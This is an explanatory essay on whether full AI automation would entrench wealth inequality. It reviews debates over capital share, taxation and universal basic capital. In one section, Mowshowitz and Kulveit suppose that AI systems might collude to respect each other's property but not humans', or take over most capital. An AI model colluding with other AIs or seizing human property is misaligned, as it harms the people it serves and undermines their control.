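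Piketty's evidence that capital and labour are substitutes comes from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, which had unusually little capital relative to their output. If capital and labour were complements, the capital share should have risen, but it dipped. Strict regulation of capital in those decades may explain the dip. Trammell and Patel also cite an argument by the economist Matthew Rognlie that the capital stock and the capital share did move in opposite directions, once you exclude housing and measure depreciation and prices properly.

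Even computer manufacturing still depends on labour. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that capital receives only about half of the income from American computers and electronics, counting the whole supply chain.

The historical record therefore shows that this premise has not been true so far. But it is weak evidence about whether it will become true, since every estimate of σ comes from an economy in which machines needed workers.

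### Could labour keep part of the income?

Substitution could become easy without the capital share reaching 100 per cent. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the share a good deal, but argues that it approaches 100 per cent only if capital grows without limit. For that to happen, the next machine must always earn enough to cover its loss of value and to persuade savers to wait for their money:

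return on the next machine > depreciation + return that savers require

Savers might require a return of 3 per cent a year. Depreciation could be far higher, because rapid progress makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year, a new machine has to earn more than 33 per cent of its price annually to be worth buying, however many machines already exist. Once returns before depreciation fall below that level, accumulation stops, and capital's share of income might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

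Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips used for AI, lose 30 per cent of their value a year, so the two sides agree on how large an obstacle depreciation is. They disagree about whether machines that build machines would overcome it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay and its critics, objects that Albrecht is asking how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it already has.

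Albrecht's point is sound, but it weakens the claim about wages more than the claim about permanent fortunes. If labour kept a quarter of all income, most people could live on their pay and save some of it. But the largest fortunes have come mainly from owning companies, so newcomers' chances of reaching the top depend more on whether they can found successful companies than on whether the capital share is 75 or 100 per cent.

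Imas suggests that labour might also keep its share because people sometimes want a human to do the work. In one of his experiments, people offered much more of their own money for a unique art print by a person than for one by an AI. When they heard there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its extra value, while the AI print's value did not change. Imas thinks the same preference could apply to part of a job. A patient may not care who fills in the insurance forms but still want a doctor to explain the diagnosis.

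If people quickly had as much as they wanted of everything machines could make, the price of those goods could fall faster than the quantity rose, and most spending would go to services performed by people. Something like this has happened with computing. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, but the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, according to research by the economist Charles Jones that Patel cites.

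Trammell accepts that this is possible but thinks it less likely. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that once people had enough horses, yogurt and tents, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, new machines gave people many new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Imas replies that nobody has collected the data needed to settle the question, such as how much extra people would pay to keep a person involved in each kind of service. Past revolutions offer some evidence, since workers moved into services as machines took over farming and manufacturing. But those services also needed workers for practical reasons, so the shift doesn't show how much people will pay for a human when a machine would do equally well.

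### Without wages or human founders

Labour matters to the distribution of wealth partly because people who own nothing can sell it. Young people save from their wages and become owners of capital by the time they retire. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end both processes. Children's wealth would depend on what their parents gave them, and a country's relative income would depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start.

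The founder of a successful company can move much further up the wealth ranking than a saver can. Small firms sometimes grow very quickly by taking customers from incumbents, and while such a firm is private, much of the gain goes to its founders and early employees. Trammell and Patel call the result "wealth churn". It makes each generation more unequal, but it stops the largest investors of the past from collecting all the new wealth. They expect churn to disappear when the entrepreneurs are machines, which people can own and leave to their heirs.

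L Rudolf L makes the fullest case for this premise in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all human work. The essay argues that talent is currently hard to buy. For example, Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started the rocket company Blue Origin. Elon Musk started SpaceX two years later with much less money, and it went on to dominate the industry. A century earlier, the Wright brothers used the profits of a bicycle shop to beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane.

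Rich investors often fail to recognise exceptional people, and exceptional people often refuse to work for them. An AI with the same abilities would not refuse, and anyone with enough computing power could run thousands of copies. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of companies without looking for founders. Rudolf concludes that outsiders would lose nearly every route to great success, with politics perhaps the least affected.

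For now, AI makes early fortunes less secure, because it lets small teams do work that used to need many employees. The premise of full automation holds only once machines can also choose what to build and run the company. Even then, a person with a modest sum might own the AI that happens to start the next giant firm. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who is not already among the richest to take unusually large risks because, although most who do so will go bust, cautious investors have no hope of catching up.

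Newcomers drove much of the recent rise in inequality at the top of the Forbes 400, and new companies have steadily diluted older fortunes. If machines founded every future company and existing owners owned those machines, that dilution would stop. But every company in the historical record had human founders, so there is no past example of an economy without them.

### Small differences in growth

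Even if the gaps between owners' fortunes stopped growing, income would be extremely unequal under full automation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and about 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's capital earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because poorer families mostly own houses, which would gain little from automation. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. If the income Gini reached 0.95, it would be far above the highest ever recorded, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

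Whether early fortunes keep their lead depends on how fast each fortune grows. If all of them grow at 10 per cent a year, every fortune becomes 117 times as large in 50 years, and nobody's rank or share changes. Scott Alexander summarised Rudolf's argument this way on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If human work earned nothing and everyone had equally good AI advisers, the economy could grow very quickly while the distribution of wealth stayed fixed.

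Trammell and Patel go further, because they expect fortunes to grow at different rates. If capital earns 15 per cent a year, a fortune grows at 12 per cent when its owner reinvests four-fifths of that income, and at 10 per cent when its owner reinvests two-thirds. The table shows the result for two such fortunes that start equal.

| Years later | Faster fortune ÷ slower fortune | Faster owner's share of their combined wealth |
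|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 100 | 6.1 | 86% |
| 200 | 37 | 97% |

The richest owner at the start will not necessarily have the fastest-growing fortune. If the slower-growing fortune began ten times larger, the faster-growing one would overtake it after about 128 years. An early fortune is therefore permanent only if its owners save and earn at least as much as everyone else. Trammell and Patel accept this, so they predict that only some of the early rich would remain among the richest.

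Trammell and Patel think the richest would usually also earn higher returns, since some investments have fixed costs and others are open only to large investors. The sultan of Oman can buy a stake in Musk's xAI before it goes public, but an ordinary American saving for retirement cannot. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent in 2025. Their essay acknowledges that AI might narrow the gap by making private companies easier to value, and by June 2026 Trammell was giving this possibility more weight. He told Patel that buying a share of the whole economy was already fairly easy and would probably get easier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public before long.

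Returns also depend on how much risk an owner takes. An investment that gains 60 per cent in half of all years and loses 40 per cent in the others has an average return of 10 per cent. But a gain followed by a loss turns $100 into $96, so an owner who stakes everything each year will typically lose about 2 per cent a year. One who stakes about 42 per cent of their fortune each year and keeps the rest in cash will typically gain about 2 per cent a year. This strategy follows the Kelly rule, which maximises a fortune's long-run growth rate. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investments to choose from, people who invest in roughly this way eventually own almost everything. Even with good AI advice, some owners would still prefer to take more risk or less.

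The historical evidence for this premise is mixed. The rich have generally saved more than the poor, but the largest American fortunes have on average grown more slowly than the stock market, and heirs have fallen behind it faster than founders. Patel's explanation is that before index funds existed, a family could easily miss the few companies that later produced most of the growth. He suggests that if the Rockefellers had been able to own a share of the whole market, their heirs would be trillionaires. This explains only part of the shortfall, because American heirs have been able to buy index funds for decades and have kept spending money, giving it away and paying tax.

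### Spending, giving and dividing

Old fortunes have often shrunk because somebody spent them. Imas told Patel that the great industrialists of the past built libraries, and that most people accumulate money partly to win the admiration of others. Patel answered that the industrialists gave their money away because they were going to die. Trammell called such losses "dissipation shocks" and said they explained why people who wanted to accumulate forever had not already taken over the economy. Without these shocks, a few owners who never tired of accumulating would be enough to take it over, because their share would keep growing while others spent.

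Under full automation, a family that squandered its capital could not earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect owners to respond by putting their wealth in trusts that stop heirs from spending it quickly. Entails once placed similar limits on the heirs of landed families, including the Ramels in Sweden, which suggests that such rules can preserve a fortune for a long time. But governments can abolish them, as most Western countries did with entails in the eighteenth, nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. American foundations must spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow the growth of a foundation whose investments earned several times as much.

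Alexander thought high returns would weaken the tendency of large families to break up fortunes. A fortune that grows 10 per cent a year for 30 years becomes 17 times as large, so each of four heirs would have more than four times what the parent started with. But if other fortunes grow equally fast, each heir's share of all wealth still falls to a quarter of the parent's. Alexander's stronger reason for doubt is that, although some rich people might have thousands of children with the help of artificial wombs and robot nannies, others would have few, and their fortunes would stay whole.

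He also pointed out that age could come to matter more than inheritance. If capital multiplied a thousandfold in a year and the government paid everyone $50,000, a person who invested half the payment would have $25 million a year later. Someone born after the rapid growth could never catch up by saving in the same way. Today's ordinary savers might therefore be very rich by the standards of later generations, though still far poorer than today's billionaires.

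### Would people still own the machines?

Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but only if several unstated premises also hold. Humans must remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions in a world of minds much more capable than their own, and have property rights that last indefinitely. He finds this combination implausible. If AI systems are allowed to own property, the best of them will earn the highest returns and end up with nearly all the capital. If they aren't, it will be hard for the economy to function, because AIs would be doing most of the trading.

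Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, made a similar objection in a comment on the essay. Kulveit argued that in a rapid transition, new kinds of capital keep appearing, and AIs will know better than people which of them will become valuable. Kulveit therefore expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. This could happen even if human owners kept every asset they had, just as the Swedish nobles' share of wealth shrank when other Swedes built factories and railways.

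Early fortunes could also be seized. Mowshowitz notes that groups with a great deal of wealth and little power have often lost their wealth, and thinks AIs might agree among themselves to respect each other's property but not humans'. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs with property of their own would have a reason not to take humans' property, because they would want their own to be secure and the seizure could disrupt the capital markets they depended on. In his proposal, people could live entirely on income from their assets, even if AIs had no use for human workers. His proposal would make a sudden seizure less likely but would not reduce dilution.

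Human governments might also lose control, or stop answering to voters. Rudolf argues that states have treated people well partly because educated, prosperous workers made them stronger, and that this incentive would disappear under full automation. Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce. If many people could do serious damage, for example with engineered viruses, the rich would still have to take account of them. Kulveit doubts this, because a virus threatens people more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. A state might also respond by controlling its population more tightly.

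History gives some idea of how secure property is under human governments. French noble families kept most of their property through a revolution, while some of the giant companies of 1912 lost everything to nationalisation. But no past case involves owners who depended on machines more capable than themselves, so this history is not evidence for or against Mowshowitz's main objection.

### Would governments redistribute?

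History is most useful for judging whether something will reset the distribution of wealth. Rudolf relies on Walter Scheidel's book *The Great Leveler*, which attributes large past reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Given that evidence, Rudolf thinks voters are unlikely to choose a radical levelling. Alexander thinks governments may well step in, because voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of economic growth might be less patient with immortal ones who do no work. Mowshowitz expects heavy redistribution if democracy survives. Trammell and Patel say redistribution would be easier than it is now, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work.

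A tax would not have to be very high to stop fortunes from diverging. If one fortune grows at 12 per cent a year and another at 10, an annual tax of 1.8 per cent on the first makes them grow at the same rate. An inheritance tax of 40 per cent, the present British rate, has almost the same effect if each owner dies after 30 years and nobody avoids the tax. But Britain's experience suggests that many would avoid it, and Mowshowitz points out that an inheritance tax raises nothing from people who do not die.

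Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, with higher rates on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They admit it would slow growth. If the tax cut the growth of capital from 10 to 8 per cent a year, after 50 years the economy would be 60 per cent smaller than without the tax, though still 47 times its original size.

Albrecht objects that workers would pay for such a tax through lower wages while wages still matter. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax. If the government takes half of the income from capital, they will invest only in machines that earn 8 per cent before tax. Firms then use fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more firms cut back on machines when they become more expensive. An international agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad,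 but they could still spend it instead of investing it. Mowshowitz answers that governments could give the revenue to the people who lost out. Albrecht's argument is strongest during the transition and weakest once people live on transfers rather than wages.

Moving capital abroad would also become easier. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts in two countries who responds to a tax increase in one by putting all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. If it earns 100 per cent, that takes less than a year. A tax on land would avoid this problem because land cannot move. But natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income, so such a tax could not raise enough to limit inequality.

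### Taxing consumption instead

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would begin with a tax on consumption. They first show why governments could not go on relying on wages. In their model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))

where α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people's hours of work respond to their pay after tax. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 50 per cent of output when the capital share is one-third, 9.5 per cent when it is nine-tenths, and about 1 per cent when it is 99 per cent.

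A constant tax on consumption falls on old fortunes as well as wages. A 25 per cent tax on everything people buy leaves them as well off as a 20 per cent tax on their wages and existing wealth. It doesn't penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend their money. If labour produced nothing, a government could in principle set an extremely high rate and share out the proceeds so that everyone consumed nearly the same amount. In practice people would evade a very high rate, and Korinek and Lockwood would then add a tax on capital income.

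Such a system could equalize living standards while leaving the largest fortunes in the same hands. In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax is efficient in the simplest version of their model. But if large investors earn higher returns, ownership still ends up completely concentrated. People who worry mainly about poverty might accept that result, but those who worry that owners will turn their wealth into political power would not.

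Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems act for themselves and use most of what they produce. Taxing human consumption would then miss most of the economy. They compare taxing AI-owned capital to harvesting a growing resource, where taking too much now leaves less to grow and taking too little means waiting needlessly. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 per cent. Taxes on robots or computing power make sense at this stage, but earlier they would discourage useful investment.

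### Giving people income or capital

Governments would also have to decide what to give people. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) arrange the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the machines that produce their income.

| Proposal | What citizens receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever owners choose to give | None |
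| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Indirect, by voting for those who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares the state owns | The state votes as a shareholder on their behalf |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus devices that can shut down equipment | Direct and physical |

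Philanthropy could in principle end poverty. Rudolf calculates that if American billionaires became about 70,000 times richer, 1 per cent of their wealth would provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. But Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy. Workers can strike today because production needs them, and a kill switch would give people without jobs a similar power. Trammell and Ho include kill switches mainly to show how far this principle could go.

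The argument for giving people capital rather than cash is that a government could stop paying a basic income once it no longer needed its citizens' work. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be exaggerated, since rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. They do see reasons for a government to hand out shares rather than rely on people to buy them with their basic income. Some people would save too little, and wide ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners. A large fund could also make private investments that are not open to small savers.

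Imas told Patel that the difficulty with basic capital is choosing what to put in people's portfolios. Shares in today's leading AI companies could become worthless if an unknown robotics firm took their business. Most of the industrial giants of 1912 eventually lost their leading positions, so a fund that held only the early leaders would be very risky. Trammell suggested that a government could use a broad tax to buy the shares on the market, and hoped that it would not seize one company because it was well known.
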